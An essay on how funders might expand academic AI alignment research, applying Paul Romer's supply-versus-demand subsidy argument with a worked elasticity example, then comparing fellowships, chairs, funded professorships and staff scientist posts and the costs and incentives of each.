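The economist Paul Romer argued for subsidising training in a 2000 paper, *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* Governments mostly subsidise demand for researchers, through research grants and tax credits for companies. Romer argued that universities are slow to train more scientists, so employers with extra money compete for the same people and much of the subsidy goes to higher pay. He wanted governments to increase supply directly, partly through fellowships that graduate students could take to any university.

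A standard model of supply and demand shows when this works. Let s be the percentage by which the supply of scientists rises when pay rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which the number employers want falls. Then, for small changes,

rise in employment = (s × rise in demand + d × rise in supply) / (s + d)

Suppose s is 0.25 and d is 1. A subsidy that raises demand by 10% then increases employment by only 2%, while training that raises supply by 10% increases it by 8%, so Romer's policy is four times as effective. But if employers have a fixed number of posts, whatever scientists' wages are, d is zero. Training then adds nothing to employment, and every extra graduate waits for a post or leaves. Biomedical professorships in the years after Romer wrote were much closer to this second case.

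Alignment has both problems, at different levels of seniority. Employers lack the supervisors to take on many more juniors, so d is low for juniors and more fellowships would do little. Experienced supervisors are scarce and take years to train, so s is low for them, and a foundation that offers generous chairs to established researchers may only move them from one employer to another. Posts for people who are nearly ready to supervise avoid both problems better, which favours something like the K99/R00 over a chair for a famous professor.

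### What these measures would need in alignment

| Measure | Funder | Department | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award that follows a postdoc into a professorship | Five years or more per person, with new awards for a decade | Opens a new post and takes over the salary | Alignment postdocs close to independence |
| Chair that supplements a professor's job | Renewable five-year terms | Already pays the basic salary | Professors willing to stay, move or change subject |
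| Fully funded professorship | Ten years, or an endowment | Takes over the salary afterwards | Researchers who would turn down a company |
| Staff scientist post | Ten years, or an endowment | Guarantees the salary between grants | Engineers and researchers who don't want their own group |
| Published outcomes | A condition in each grant | Helps trace former trainees | None |

Few funders have shown that they will commit for a decade. The Future of Life Institute has paused its awards, and even Canada's government left its chairs programme in doubt. A foundation could reassure a department by paying ten years' funding upfront, but it could not then withdraw the money if the research went badly.

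How long a post is worth funding also depends on the funder's expectations about AI. If the risk that alignment research comes too late is the same every year, and the median time remaining is five years, a ten-year post provides about 5.4 useful years on average. Extending it by another 20 years adds only 1.7. A funder with that view gains little by making the post permanent. Candidates may still insist on a permanent post, because they will need an income whatever happens to the field.

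Departments would have to promise a salary from a budget that is shrinking in many places because fewer master's students are enrolling. They also have an incentive to accept a donor's money for a professor they would have hired anyway. A funder can reduce this risk by asking for a post beyond the department's hiring plan and paying only once the new professor starts, but the department can still quietly plan fewer posts the following year.

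Some candidates would turn down these posts, as many already turn down offers from computing departments. The typical assistant professor earns about $115,000 a year less than the bottom of METR's salary range for technical staff. Paying that difference would add about 17% to the cost of the professorship in the example, before benefits. Giving all four students the maximum MATS allowance for computing power would more than double the total.
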